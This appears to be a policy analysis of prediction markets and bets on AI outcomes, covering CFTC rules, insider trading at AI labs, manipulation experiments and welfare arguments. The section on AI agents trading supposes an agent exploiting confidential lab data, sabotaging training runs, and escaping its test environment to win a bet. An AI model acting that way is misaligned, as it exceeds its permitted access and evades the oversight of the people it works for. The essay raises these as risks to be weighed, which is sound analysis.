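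An attack on a power grid is a crime if a person carries it out. It still matters whether the CFTC also classifies the attack as terrorism or war, because it has said it expects to ban nearly all contracts on those, but apparently not nearly all contracts on other crimes. A hospital that wanted to hedge against a blackout might therefore be able to keep its contract if the CFTC treated the attack as ordinary crime. If an AI system attacked the grid without anyone telling it to, there might be no crime at all, since an AI can't be prosecuted and its owner may not have intended any harm. An exchange could avoid the question by listing a contract on any blackout that affected a million people for a day. That contract would probably fall outside the special rule, even though it would pay out if an attack caused the blackout.

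A missile strike on a data center is much easier to classify as war. The owner might have a good reason to hedge against it, but that argument is unlikely to succeed given the CFTC's stated expectation. Secret sabotage or malware would be harder to classify, because it isn't obvious when they become war.

The moratorium contract settles on an act of Congress, which is lawful and isn't a game. But if Congress passed the moratorium, a contract on whether a company would break it would involve unlawful activity, so the CFTC could review that contract.

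### Whether a private bet is a swap

The special rule applies to exchanges, but another part of the Act might make some private bets illegal. The Act's definition of a swap includes any agreement for a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read literally, this covers both the August 2026 bet on growth and Caplan's $100 bet on the end of the world.

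Only "eligible contract participants," most of which are institutions, may enter into a swap outside a registered exchange. An individual qualifies only with more than $10 million invested on a discretionary basis, or more than $5 million if the swap hedges a risk to something they own or owe. Read literally, the rule made the growth bet illegal unless every participant met one of these thresholds.

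Courts might well reject that reading, since it would also outlaw a $10 bet between colleagues on an election. The CFTC and SEC said in 2012 that ordinary consumer arrangements are not swaps, but they meant arrangements such as loans and service contracts, so the statement may not cover a simple bet. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova 2026) reports that the CFTC excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition in October 2026. The exclusion suggests that the definition might otherwise cover ordinary wagers, and it would not help two acquaintances who bet without a sportsbook license. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) lists off-exchange contracts that resemble event contracts among the subjects the CFTC may address in later rules.

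In practice, the risk is probably greater for people who run a betting business than for friends who bet with each other. In 2022 the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for offering event contracts without registering. A website that charged a fee to match pessimists like Colbourn with optimists would look a lot like Polymarket.

An agreement's wording also affects whether it counts as a swap. A prepaid bet written as an ordinary loan is hard to call a swap, because payment doesn't depend on any event. Ava and Ben's deal over totalism might not be a swap either, because the truth of a moral theory has no obvious commercial consequence apart from the payments they agreed on.

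Calling a private bet a swap wouldn't protect the bettors from state gambling laws. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on registered exchanges, which doesn't extend to private bets, so two people in New York could break both federal and state law with a single bet.

### The dispute with the states

The states object that exchanges use federal law to offer gambling. A CFTC-supervised exchange can sell sports contracts in all fifty states without the licenses or high taxes that states impose on sportsbooks. The CFTC replies that Congress created it in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules. It cites a 2026 decision in a case Kalshi brought, in which a federal appeals court wrote that the Act "grants the CFTC exclusive regulatory authority over event contracts". The CFTC has also supported another exchange against Nevada in a different appeals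 court. In October it proposed to write its claim of exclusive jurisdiction into its regulations, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

In a July comment on behalf of Ohio and 43 other states, the Ohio Attorney General (2026) argued that the CFTC had no authority to adopt the June proposal and that the proposal was arbitrary. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* pointed out that the proposal would not resolve the dispute over jurisdiction. On the day the CFTC approved the final rule, Gayed still counted state lawsuits among the risks to the industry.

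The states care mostly about sports, but if they win in court, the ruling could affect contracts on AI too. New York's broad ban on betting, for example, might prevent a translator from buying a contract on an AI milestone. With fewer traders, the price would also be less informative for everyone else.

State law also matters within the special rule, because the list includes activity that is unlawful in *any* state. In 2023 the CFTC argued that Kalshi's election contracts qualified because many states prohibit betting on elections. The new definition of "involve" blocks that argument, since the contracts settle on the election and not on the betting. But if one state made it a crime to train AI models above a certain size, a contract on whether a company would train such a model there would seem to involve unlawful activity, and the CFTC could ban it nationwide.

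### Whether the CFTC is tying its own hands

The June proposal would make it harder for the CFTC to ban a contract. A ban would require written findings that weigh the relevant factors and explain any departure from earlier decisions. If the agency missed its deadline for a decision, the contract would be allowed. Exchanges listed about 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. At that rate, staff would have to screen about 44 contracts in every ten-day window, although the proposal would let them review similar contracts together.

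The ten-day limit is especially awkward for long-term contracts on AI. Suppose an exchange lists a contract in 2027 on whether an AI-enabled attack will shut down a power grid by 2035, and the CFTC doesn't review it because such an attack seems far-fetched. If AI makes these attacks easy by 2030, it will be too late for the CFTC to begin a review under the special rule. It could still act if the contract had become easy to manipulate, but it would have to use other powers and meet different legal requirements.

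The CFTC defends the procedure by arguing that a ban does serious harm. A ban removes a means of hedging and a source of information, and it closes out the positions of people who relied on the contract. Congress also set the 90-day limit. These are good reasons to give an exchange a fair hearing, but they don't justify losing the power to review a contract after ten days. A rule that let the CFTC reopen the question when circumstances changed would have kept both the hearing and the power to review the contract later.

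Eight senators asked the CFTC for a categorical ban on contracts involving elections, war, military action, terrorism and sports. Such a ban would be easier to enforce, but of the five AI contracts, it would clearly cover only the one on strikes on data centers, which the CFTC already expects to ban.

### Britain licenses the bookmaker

Great Britain regulates who offers a bet more than what the bet is about. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include bets on whether anything will happen and whether anything is true. A company that matches bettors needs a license from the Gambling Commission, but the Act has no equivalent of the special rule's list. The commission can cancel a bet that was substantially unfair, for instance because somebody cheated. Two people who bet privately, and not as a business, don't need a license and don't need to have $10 million.

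British law restricts contracts on financial measures more than US law does. Since 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, has banned them from selling binary options to ordinary consumers. These options pay either a fixed sum or nothing, as event contracts do, and they can be based on official economic statistics. A public contract on GDP growth might therefore be one of the hardest AI-related contracts to sell in Britain, though it would probably be the easiest to list in the United States.

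## Insider trading, manipulation and incentives to cause the outcome

When the CFTC decides whether a contract is contrary to the public interest, it has to consider whether traders might misuse confidential information or manipulate the price. Traders might also cause the event themselves to collect on their bets. These problems do different kinds of harm. Trading on confidential information usually makes the price more accurate, while manipulation makes it less accurate. Someone who causes an accident to win a bet mostly harms people who never traded.

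### Trading on a laboratory's secrets

In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Wired first reported the firing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes its story. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

Other people may have done the same. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched Polymarket's public ledger for suspicious bets on OpenAI and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (accounts identified by a code, not a name). In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets were used to stake a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used another new wallet to bet on his return and made more than $16,000.

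None of this proves insider trading. Newspapers were already reporting talks about Altman's return, so an outsider could have made the same bet. If 1,000 new wallets each make one bet with a 10% chance of winning, about 100 will win, and anyone looking for lucky newcomers will find them.

Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) describes a study with the same difficulty, by a nonprofit called the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. The study found 152 wallets that had made $8 million on military markets and won 97.2% of the time. But it selected wallets that had placed a successful long-shot bet soon after opening, which partly explains the high success rate. One of the nonprofit's founders also warned that large traders and bots copy unusual bets. Even so, it is hard to believe that 13 new wallets staked $309,486 on the browser by chance. Some of their owners probably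 knew the date or were copying somebody who did.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential" to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, risking about $2.75 million. The bets were on the most-searched people of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). About a month earlier, prosecutors had charged a US soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, alleging that the soldier made 13 bets on US action in or relating to Venezuela (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Should Your Company Policy Cover Prediction Markets?*, 2026).

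By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026).

Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other firms in March for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found that few had explicit rules. Those that now have rules differ in how much they forbid. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, while the gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars any event contract connected to the company. A narrow rule like OpenAI's lets staff hedge against losing their jobs to AI, but the company has to work out what each trader knew.

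### What the public learns from insiders

Some people think insiders should trade. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a post on a forum about AI risk, argues that prices could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI companies, and suggests subsidizing the most important markets.

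The Maduro market is a discouraging test of the idea that insider trading informs the public. The price had hovered around 5 cents. Late on the night of the operation, it rose to 8.5 and then 12.5 cents before the United States ordered American commercial aircraft out of Venezuelan airspace (Nusca 2026, *Prediction markets and the insider trading problem*). One new account had invested more than $30,000 the day before and made over $400,000. Its owner made so much because the price barely moved, which also meant that the public learned very little. A lone insider wants to buy quietly, but prices should reveal more about a secret that hundreds of employees share for months, since each has a reason to trade before the others do.

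The contracts would also have to cover something policymakers need to know. The suspicious OpenAI bets were mostly on product launches, and few officials would benefit from learning a browser's launch date two days early. A contract on whether an unreleased model can help design a pathogen would be more useful to them. But it would pay out only if somebody later revealed the answer, so a company could prevent the payout by keeping the answer secret.

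The post acknowledges that markets might leak dangerous information. A sudden price rise could reveal to rival laboratories or governments that a particular line of research works, and so speed up a race between them. A company that expects leaks might also tell fewer of its staff about a safety problem, leaving fewer people able to fix it. The post adds that trading could concentrate more wealth in the laboratories, which have better information and better AI to trade with.

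Insiders' profits come from the people they trade with. Suppose a contract has a 20% chance of paying $1. One trader in ten knows the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. Someone who sells to any buyer will lose money to the insiders, so she has to charge about 23 cents to break even. A translator who wants to insure her income would then pay 3 cents more than the contract is worth on average. If too many people like her stay away, the insiders will have nobody to trade with either.

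### Moving the price to mislead

Once journalists and officials quote a market's price, somebody may want to distort it. A company about to sell shares might want traders to seem confident that it will soon announce AGI, and a campaigner might want a disaster to look likely. Many economists have thought that such manipulation rarely works for long, because other traders can easily profit by correcting a false price.

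Early laboratory experiments suggested that prediction markets can resist manipulation. In a 2006 study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus for pushing the price up. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulators failed. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), Hanson and Oprea used a mathematical model to argue that manipulation can even improve prices. Manipulators pay too much or sell too cheaply, so informed traders can earn more, which gives more people a reason to become informed.

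But these manipulators had limited money or had to bear their own losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, tested one who had more money and did not bear his trading losses. Eight traders each had 300 units of experimental money and a clue about whether an asset would pay 100 units or nothing. The clues were correct two-thirds of the time. The manipulator knew the answer and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money. He was paid only for misleading a group of forecasters who were watching the market.

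In two sessions without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 in one and 0.59 in the other. With manipulators it was 0.02, so forecasters could learn almost nothing from the price. The experimenters ran only one session of each kind and designed the test to favor the manipulator. Still, the experiment shows that traders can't always correct a false price when a manipulator has enough money and doesn't care about losing it.

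*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) provides the best evidence from real markets. Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 markets, many of them about AI, on Manifold, a site where users trade a play currency that could at the time be converted into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each market to have its price pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five, or left alone. Each push cost at most the equivalent of a $2 donation.

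| Time after the trade | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half the distortion remained two months later, even though bots that look for mispriced contracts do much of the trading on Manifold. One likely reason is that traders treat the price as evidence. If someone raises it from 40% to 45%, other traders may assume that the buyer knew something and revise their estimates. In markets with more traders than the median, a third of the distortion disappeared within a week, compared with a sixth in the other markets.

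Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. They spent $15.72 per market on average to move each price by four points. The gap narrowed faster, but it had not closed after six days, when the site shut these markets down.

Most contracts on AI are thinly traded enough for this to matter. By June, traders had exchanged $78,000 on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. Even if all that money were still in the market, a manipulator who brought $39,000 would hold a third of the total, the same share as the manipulator in Deck's experiment. His expected loss would be smaller. If the true chance is 12% and he buys 100,000 contracts at an average of 17 cents, he loses $5,000 on average, which is a low price for a headline that traders expect AGI.

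People may distrust prices even if nobody manipulates them. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, reports an experiment in which managers who merely suspected manipulation relied less on the market and chose worse policies. A thin AI market could therefore be useless to people who suspect manipulation, as well as misleading to those who trust its prices.

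### When a bet becomes a bounty

In 2003 the Pentagon planned a Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded on political and economic developments in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon canceled it the next day. Critics feared that terrorists would profit from their own attacks or trade to distract attention from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when terrorists would strike, but the critics' objection would be valid for a market that did.

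The extreme case of an incentive to cause the outcome is the assassination market, which the American engineer Jim Bell proposed in the 1990s. People would pay anonymously into a prize for whoever correctly predicted the date of a named person's death, and the killer would be best placed to predict it. The contributors would be willing to lose their money because they wanted the person dead. Ordinary traders, by contrast, want to win, so they stop betting if they suspect that someone controls the outcome.

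This limits how much a saboteur can earn from an ordinary market. Let q be the price of a contract, s the chance of the event if he acts, and C what the act costs him, including the risk of punishment. Buying N contracts and then acting pays, on average, if

N × (s − q) > C.

At a price of 10 cents, someone who can make the event certain gains 90 cents per contract. If the act costs him $100,000, he needs about 111,000 contracts to break even. He would pay $11,100 for them, and other traders must have staked the $100,000 he would win. If the act works only half the time, he needs 250,000 contracts to break even on average, and other traders must have staked $225,000.

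The table applies this to three acts that succeed for certain, again at 10 cents a contract. The costs are rough guesses for illustration.

| Act | Cost to the saboteur | His stake | What others must stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a product launch past a deadline | $50,000 | $5,600 | $50,000 |
| Ruining the training of a large model | $2 million | $222,000 | $2 million |
| Attacking a data center | $20 million | $2.2 million | $20 million |

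Traders have exchanged at least $319,365 on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*. Trading reached $15.3 million in another market, about which company would have the best AI model at the end of June, according to Blockchain News' *Trump officials meet Anthropic as Polymarket puts it at 91%*. Both figures overstate what a saboteur could win, because they count a contract every time it changes hands and because his own buying would raise the price he pays. The $1.2 million that Spagnuolo allegedly made across several markets is probably a better guide to what one person can make.

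On these numbers, a bet could easily make it worthwhile for an employee to delay a launch by a day, and might almost make it worthwhile to ruin a training run. It would not make it worthwhile to attack a data center, and anyone planning such an attack could already make more by betting against AI shares. The people to worry about are those who can easily change a result, such as an engineer who schedules releases or a contractor who maintains a benchmark. A chief executive usually owns so much company stock that winnings of this size would hardly matter.

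### Who holds which side

Every event contract gives one person a reason to want the event and another an equal reason to prevent it. Suppose a pessimist spends $100 on contracts that a moratorium on data centers will pass. At 20 cents each, she gets 500 contracts, which pay her $500 if the moratorium passes and pay whoever took the other side $500 if it fails. If the other side is a thousand strangers, none of them will lobby against the moratorium for 50 cents. If it is a company planning to build data centers, the company already has reason to oppose the moratorium. The bet is dangerous mainly if the other side is someone with a lot of influence and little else at stake in the outcome, such as a legislator with a deciding vote.

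A bet against disaster can instead give someone a stake in safety. The effect is negligible for extinction, because Grilo's wish to survive was already a stronger incentive than Colbourn's €20,000, but it could matter for smaller accidents. If an AI company held 10 million contracts that each paid $1 provided AI caused no mass-casualty accident by 2030, a precaution that cut the risk by three percentage points would raise the expected payout by $300,000. The company should then be willing to spend $200,000 on the precaution, even if it would not have done so without the contracts.

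Someone else would have to hold the contracts that pay if the accident happens, ideally people who would lose more from the accident than the contracts would pay them. A hospital that would lose $1 million in a blackout and holds contracts paying $600,000 would still be better off without one. If the contracts paid $1.5 million, the hospital would profit from a blackout and have less reason to maintain its backup generator.

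### Private agreements

Two people who bet privately know whom they are dealing with. Caplan could refuse to bet on a launch date with someone who works at OpenAI, while a trader on Polymarket sees only the other party's wallet address. But if a private bettor is deceived, she bears the whole loss, and nobody else learns anything from the trade. Private bets usually have no public price to distort, although a dishonest party could try to influence the arbiter. Ava and Ben, for example, can't change whether totalism is true, but either could try to influence the developer whose AI model will judge it.

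Some parties have much more power over the outcome than others. None of the five people who bet on US growth can make output per person rise by 15% in a year. The United States and China could greatly affect a race between them, and their agreement would have far higher stakes than any public market. The terms of an agreement can still leave both sides wanting a good result. Before their deal, Annie and Bob would each have gained 90 units if total wealth grew. Afterwards Annie gains 128 and Bob gains 52, so neither has a reason to hold growth back, though Bob would make less effort to promote it.

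### When AI agents trade

An AI agent that writes code for a laboratory may see the same secrets as the laboratory's engineers. If it also manages somebody's trading account, it could use those secrets without anyone telling it to, and a rule written for employees might not cover it. A model that works for many companies could collect secrets from all of them. It might be hard to show afterwards whether an AI had traded on a secret or just made a good forecast.

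Faster traders could correct false prices sooner, but the gaps on Manifold persisted, which suggests that automated trading alone isn't enough. If many agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake, and a manipulator could buy access to that model and test strategies on it first. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that well-chosen comments might move prices without trading, and AI could write those comments cheaply.

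Agents could also make sabotage cheaper. If ruining a training run costs $2 million, and $1.9 million of that is compensation for the risk of prison, an agent that ignores punishment needs to win only $100,000. Its owner could still be liable, but might not know what it had done. This is a particular problem for markets on AI's own behavior. If people traded on how many AI systems escape from their test environments each year, an agent told to maximize its profits could buy contracts on a high number and then escape.

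## Whether such trades should be permitted

An exchange could keep insiders and saboteurs out of its AI contracts, and people would still disagree about whether the law should allow the trades at all. Forethought defends early agreements with the usual case for any voluntary deal, which covers bets too:

1. Each party expects to gain, by its own beliefs and values.
2. The deal harms nobody else.
3. People should be free to make deals that benefit some and harm nobody.

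Supporters claim further benefits. Prices inform the public about what may happen. People who staked their wealth on a correct view would gain influence. A treaty between great powers would leave control of the future less concentrated, so that different societies could compare results and trade.

Winning one bet is only weak evidence that a bettor is well informed, which weakens the claim that these bets would shift influence to well-informed people. Suppose half of all bettors are well informed and win 60% of the time, while the rest win 40% of the time. After one bet, only 60% of the winners are well informed. Most people will make their largest bet on AI only once, so luck has little chance to even out. Giving the winners more influence could also leave future influence more concentrated.

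### Two people who cannot both be right

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In the first, a person who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with somebody who prefers bananas. Both gain, and an onlooker has no reason to object, because tastes can't be mistaken. In the second, two people bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two-thirds and the other one-third, so each expects to gain, but at least one of them is wrong.

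Economists usually approve of any trade that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, which they call a Pareto improvement. Each person's own beliefs decide whether that person is better off, so both trades qualify. Gilboa and colleagues propose a stricter standard, no-betting Pareto dominance, which has two conditions:

- Everyone involved prefers the trade, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single set of probabilities that would lead everyone to prefer it, if they all held it.

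Nobody has to actually hold those probabilities.

In Nora's bet with Pavel, she pays $30 now for $100 if AI triples economic growth. Suppose both are risk-averse and the rest of their wealth doesn't depend on growth. The bet is then worthwhile for Nora only if the chance of that tripling is above 30%, since otherwise she takes a risk for no average gain. For the same reason, Pavel needs the chance to be below 30%. No single probability makes the bet worthwhile for both, so it fails. The same is true of every pure bet, because it only moves money between people.

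Annie and Bob's agreement to insure his future wealth passes easily, since they agree that the odds are even. Any shared probability of growth between about 21% and 62% would justify it for both. The deal would pass even if Annie put the chance at 70% and Bob put it at 30%, because both would still want it if they shared a probability of 50%. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter rule, under which everyone must gain according to each party's actual beliefs. With those differing beliefs, the deal would fail, because Bob pays too much for his cover if the chance of growth is 70%, as Annie believes.

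The no-betting test can be too lenient. Suppose two investors each put $2 million into an AI project. One is certain it will produce a medical system, which would pay her $3 million and him nothing. The other is certain it will produce a trading system, which would pay him $3 million and her nothing. Both are certain it won't produce superintelligence, which would pay each of them $4 million. The project passes the test because both would expect to gain if they thought superintelligence was likely enough, even though neither thinks it is possible. Gilboa and colleagues defend this kind of result by arguing that people who disagree so sharply may also be wrong about what they agree on.

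It may also rule out too much when people don't have definite probabilities in mind, as Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*. Most people who think about transformative AI probably don't have definite probabilities.

### Whether officials should stop a bet

Even if Nora and Pavel can't both be right, that alone is no reason to stop them from betting. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks why the state should come between two adults who know that they disagree, want to bet anyway and harm nobody else. He regards beliefs as part of a person's preferences, much like tastes. That is hard to accept for forecasts about AI, because forecasts, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and Nora would want to know if her 40% was badly wrong.

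Duffie's practical objection is stronger. Nora would pay up to 40 cents for a contract on fast growth because she thinks the chance is 40%. Another buyer might put the chance at 20% but also pay up to 40 cents, because she expects a dollar to be worth 2.7 times as much to her if growth is fast. Nora is betting and the other buyer is insuring herself, but their trades are identical. To tell them apart, an official would have to find out what each of them believes, and either could lie.

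Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, go further and prove that a regulator who accepts three reasonable-looking conditions must allow every voluntary trade. The conditions are:

- Allow any trade among people who share the same beliefs.
- If several such trades are each acceptable, allow them side by side.
- If two unrelated trades are acceptable side by side, allow either one alone.

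An example with four people shows how the proof works. Ann and Cai think AI has a two-thirds chance of reaching a milestone, and Bill and Djal think it has a one-third chance. Cai will be poor if AI misses the milestone, so Ann insures her. Djal will be poor if AI reaches it, so Bill insures him. Each pair agrees on the odds, so the regulator allows both deals. But if all four pool their payments, the result is the same as if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. The regulator has therefore allowed that combination, and by the last condition must allow Ann and Bill's bet on its own.

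The regulator should reject the last condition. The four-person arrangement was worth allowing because it protected Cai and Djal, and that reason is gone once they leave. On a public exchange, though, nobody can see who is insuring whom. If officials drove out everyone like Ann and Bill, Cai and Djal might find nobody to trade with.

Gilboa and colleagues are themselves cautious about policy, and find the case for restrictions strongest when institutions manage other people's money. A pension fund that bet its members' savings on AGI arriving by 2030 could not justify this by saying that adults may act on their own beliefs, because its members did not choose that belief.

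### What gambling costs and what it teaches

*An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Weyl and Posner 2012) argues that gamblers harm themselves by taking on risk that nobody pays them to bear. The harm depends heavily on the stake. If two people with $100,000 each, who both value wealth logarithmically, bet $1,000 at even odds on something that really is 50% likely, the bet is as bad for each of them as losing about $5 for certain. If they bet $50,000, it is as bad as losing about $13,400.

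| Stake on each side | Cost of the risk to each person |
|---|---|
| $100 | 5 cents |
| $1,000 | $5 |
| $10,000 | $501 |
| $50,000 | $13,397 |

A $100 bet costs Nora and Pavel 10 cents in total, so even a small benefit makes it worthwhile. They have to define fast growth exactly before they bet, and one of them later has to admit having been wrong, two things people rarely do when they only argue about AI over dinner.

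Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara, quoted in Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets*, defends public markets by saying that people who want to be right will do more research and bring more information to the market. Weyl and Posner are doubtful, and would count the information as a benefit only if it helped people plan or governments decide. They think some markets on politics or international affairs might qualify, but not markets on the lives of celebrities. By that standard, a contract that helped a translator decide whether to retrain would be easier to justify than one on which company will have the best AI model at the end of June.

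### Licensing insurance and refusing gambling

Weyl and Posner propose an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. A firm that invented a financial product would have to show the agency that people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. The agency would estimate how many people stood to lose money from the event the product covered, and what other protection they could buy. To predict how much people would gamble on the product, it could ask professional forecasters what the product was worth, and if they agreed, few people would bet on it.

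Contracts on AGI would do badly on that measure, since forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. But the public can learn the most from a market price when experts disagree widely.

The agency could approve a product provisionally and check later how people used it. Weyl and Posner describe a crude check, which counts the contracts bought for insurance and for gambling, and a better one, which compares the gains from insurance with the losses from gambling. The two checks can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI passes a milestone costs 50 cents, and everyone agrees that the chance is 50%. A translator will have $50,000 if AI misses the milestone and $20,000 if it passes. If she values wealth logarithmically, spending $500 on contracts is worth about $232 to her. If 1,000 translators do this, and 20,000 gamblers with savings of $100,000 each buy $100 of contracts,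 the gamblers hold 80% of the contracts. But the translators gain about $232,000 in total, while the gamblers, if they value wealth the same way, lose about $1,000 in total from the added risk.

The agency would ban the product under the crude check, because gamblers have bought four times as many contracts as translators have. But the translators have gained about $232,000 in total, while the gamblers have lost about $1,000, and the sellers have lost about as much if they also made $100 bets. The better check therefore strongly favors the product. However, eighteen gamblers who each staked $50,000 would lose enough to cancel the entire gain.

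The agency could restrict who may buy a mixed product instead of banning it. In eighteenth-century England, people took out life insurance on politicians to gamble on their deaths. Parliament responded by requiring buyers to have an insurable interest, meaning that they would lose something if the person died. A similar rule would let the translator buy a contract on the milestone and keep gamblers out. She would still need a seller, and if sellers also had to have an insurable interest, she would have to find someone who loses money when AI disappoints, such as an investor in data centers.

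Officials might judge all this badly. Massachusetts regulators banned sales of Apple's shares when the company went public because they thought the price was too high. Truth on the Market's *Potential Problems with an FDA Model for Regulating Financial Products* (2012) cites the case and argues that officials would be too cautious, because the press and Congress blame them for approving a product that hurts people, but hardly anyone notices a good product they refused.

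Demand is hard to predict as well. Weyl and Posner think their agency would have approved contracts on regional house prices, which looked like useful insurance for homeowners. An exchange launched such contracts in 2006, but traders took positions worth only $612 million over about a year and a half.

### Consenting to something nobody understands

Forethought's main worry about its proposal is that people would trade away vast resources before they understood what they were giving up. Someone who has never wanted more than a comfortable life might sell her claim to a star, and later discover causes she would have spent it on. The worry applies to outright sales as much as to insurance, since an impatient person could sell almost everything she will ever own to pay for a few good years now.

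Forethought cites Russia's privatization in the 1990s as a warning. According to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, some 144 million people received vouchers with a face value of about $25, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. In Forethought's account, most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the country's wealth.

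The figures don't fit very well with the account that nearly everyone in Russia sold their vouchers at once. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reported that 30% of Russians sold their vouchers for cash and an estimated 46% invested them. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, in *Privatizing Russia*, count 40 million shareholders by July 1994. They helped run the reform and had reason to present it favorably, but even so, their figure is hard to reconcile with that account.

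Many of those who held on to their vouchers also did badly. Some investment schemes took people's vouchers and disappeared. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds*, the active funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with a share of the privatized companies only about a quarter as large. The state and company insiders held far more. In late 1995 the government pledged shares in a dozen large companies, worth $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, as security for loans. Well-connected bankers came to own several of those companies without having to get vouchers from anyone.

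A ban on selling vouchers would have protected Russians who sold too cheaply, but it would not have helped those whose fund vanished or stopped the loan deals. The Russian case is therefore a better warning about who writes the rules for distributing new wealth than about people agreeing to foolish trades. If governments ever hand out claims to stars, those rules may matter more than whether people can sell the claims early.

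#### Bad luck and bad reasoning

Regretting a sale, like losing a bet, doesn't show that someone reasoned badly. A voucher fetched nearly 50,000 rubles on 25 March 1994 and only 20,000 by 1 June, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. Someone who sold in June was less lucky than someone who sold in March, but not necessarily more foolish. A family that sold in either month because it needed food may have made a good decision.

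Suppose someone sells a claim on future resources for $10,000, and it turns out to be worth $10 million. If the best estimate at the time was a 1 in 2,000 chance of that, the claim was worth $5,000 on average and she did well to sell. If anyone familiar with the subject would have said 1 in 10, it was worth $1 million and she sold it for a hundredth of its value. The buyer's profit is the same in both cases, so a court that wanted to cancel only the foolish sale would have to work out what a sensible person would have thought years earlier, before an intelligence explosion made the answer look obvious.

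Mistakes would also be harder to repair than they are now. Someone who loses $50,000 today and can save $5,000 a year from her wages recovers in about ten years. If employers no longer pay for human work, she may never recover. That is a good reason to keep people from betting most of what they own on a disagreement. It is also a reason to let them buy insurance, because a translator who can't earn back a loss needs insurance against it more. If the law prevents her from buying any, she may suffer an equally permanent loss that she would have paid to avoid.

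### Harm to people outside the deal

The premise that nobody else is harmed is plausible for a $100 bet but much less so for the largest agreements. Annie and Bob start with equal wealth, but if total wealth grows, their deal leaves her with 65% of what the two of them own. If many cautious people sold their upside to a few who didn't mind risk, those few would own most of the wealth in the richest future. Ava could do something similar by buying claims on totalism from nine people like Ben. The sellers would all have consented, but their neighbors, who hadn't, might object if wealth still buys political power.

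A treaty between great powers is the opposite case, since it would leave resources less concentrated than a race that one country wins outright. But it would still divide those resources between two governments. The rest of the world would have no part in the division, and neither would the citizens of either country if their government became able to ignore them.

Later generations would also have to live with the terms. Private debts are a minor problem, because an heir whose parent lost a bet is in much the same position as one whose parent spent the money. A treaty could bind people for centuries. But they would inherit some division of resources anyway, and without a treaty the winner of the AI race might decide it. They have a reasonable complaint only if the treaty leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, or makes a bad division harder to change.

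Another objection is that people alive today have no right to trade resources that nobody owns yet. Advocates of free vouchers in Russia argued that citizens deserved a share of the factories because they had helped to build the country's wealth, as Supyan explains. That argument doesn't apply to the stars, which nobody helped to make. Private parties can fairly answer that they trade only whatever claims the law eventually gives them. If the law gives Beth and Bill no right to any star, their agreement doesn't create one. But two governments that divide the stars between them and defend the division by force would be creating the claims they were trading. The objection is therefore strongest against the great-power treaty, which is also the agreement that Forethought most wants to see.

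### Profiting from catastrophe

Fires around Los Angeles in January 2025 killed 31 people directly and at least 409 indirectly. By mid-January, Polymarket users had bet more than $1.2 million on how far the fires would spread, how long they would last and what the political consequences would be. Many people found this disgusting. Pietruska reports that some bettors were uneasy too, and one wrote, "I hope I do lose." Others pointed out that the market gave somebody a reason to commit arson.

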